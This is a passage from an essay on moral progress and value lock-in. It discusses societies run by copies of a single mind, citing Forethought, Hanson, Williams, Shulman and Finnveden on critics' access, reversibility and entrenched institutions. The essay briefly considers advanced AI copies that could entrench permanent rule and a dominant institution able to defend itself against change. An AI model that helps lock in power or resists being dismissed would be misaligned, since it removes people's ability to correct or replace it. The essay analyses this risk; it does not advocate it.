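The copy's makers could also guarantee that its critics can always reach it. Forethought points out that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people feel pressure to justify their views, and that a dictator never has to face this pressure. Regular meetings with critics would restore some of that pressure, but they would take up a lot of a fast copy's time, and some critics would lie or manipulate. Being heard also gives critics less influence than a vote would, as the Germantown petitioners discovered. To be effective, critics would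 probably need the power to delay or block the copy's actions, and then it would no longer rule alone.

Each of these rules needs someone strong enough to enforce it. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, warns that a central power strong enough to protect a long period of moral reflection could itself cause lock-in. If a second copy of the same person enforced the rules, it would share the first copy's blind spots.

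Williams offers advice that applies whichever error people are making. He says a society should save resources for moral emergencies, much as it stockpiles supplies for war, because ending a wrong costs money and its victims may deserve compensation. It should also avoid arrangements that are hard to undo. His example is the American town built entirely around cars. If people discovered a strong moral reason to give up private cars, they would have to rebuild almost the whole town.

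A country whose officials, judges and engineers were all copies would be even less flexible. It might recognise the copies' error but find that nobody else knew how to do their jobs. Training people for these jobs would be expensive, and would look wasteful as long as the copies did them better, but it would allow the country to dismiss the copies.

Williams also wants society to discover its errors sooner by improving how good ideas spread. He thinks this could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, including more austere lives, less privacy, and a medical system that puts keeping people productive ahead of prolonging the lives of the old and dying. The last suggestion is alarming because Appiah listed the institutional care of the elderly among the practices that future generations may condemn. Williams accepts that some of these measures might themselves be wrongs that later people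 would have to reverse.

### When stability protects good values

Change can make a society worse, so stability does not always hinder moral progress. Whitefield helped persuade Georgia's trustees to lift their ban on slavery, and a ban that was harder to lift would have been better. Shulman notes that a workforce of matching copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution as easily as permanent totalitarianism. It could also stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, which might otherwise end civilization and moral progress with it.

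Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to build institutions that can change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A copy could be useful in such an institution. For example, it might guard the right to vote but have no say in how anyone votes. Its blind spots would still matter if it had to decide who counted as a voter, because a copy of a mind from 1770 might guard elections faithfully for centuries while excluding women.

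Finnveden and colleagues also argue only that lock-in would be feasible with advanced AI, not that it is likely. They are fairly confident that people could store values exactly and that a dominant institution could defend itself, but less sure that anyone could remove every source of drift. They acknowledge that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could never change, even if they changed their minds.

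Forethought is more worried. It expects that once people can secure their power for a long time, some will try, as rulers often have. Someone who feared that fascists might take over could think it reckless not to lock in liberal values first, and a fascist could reason the same way about liberals.
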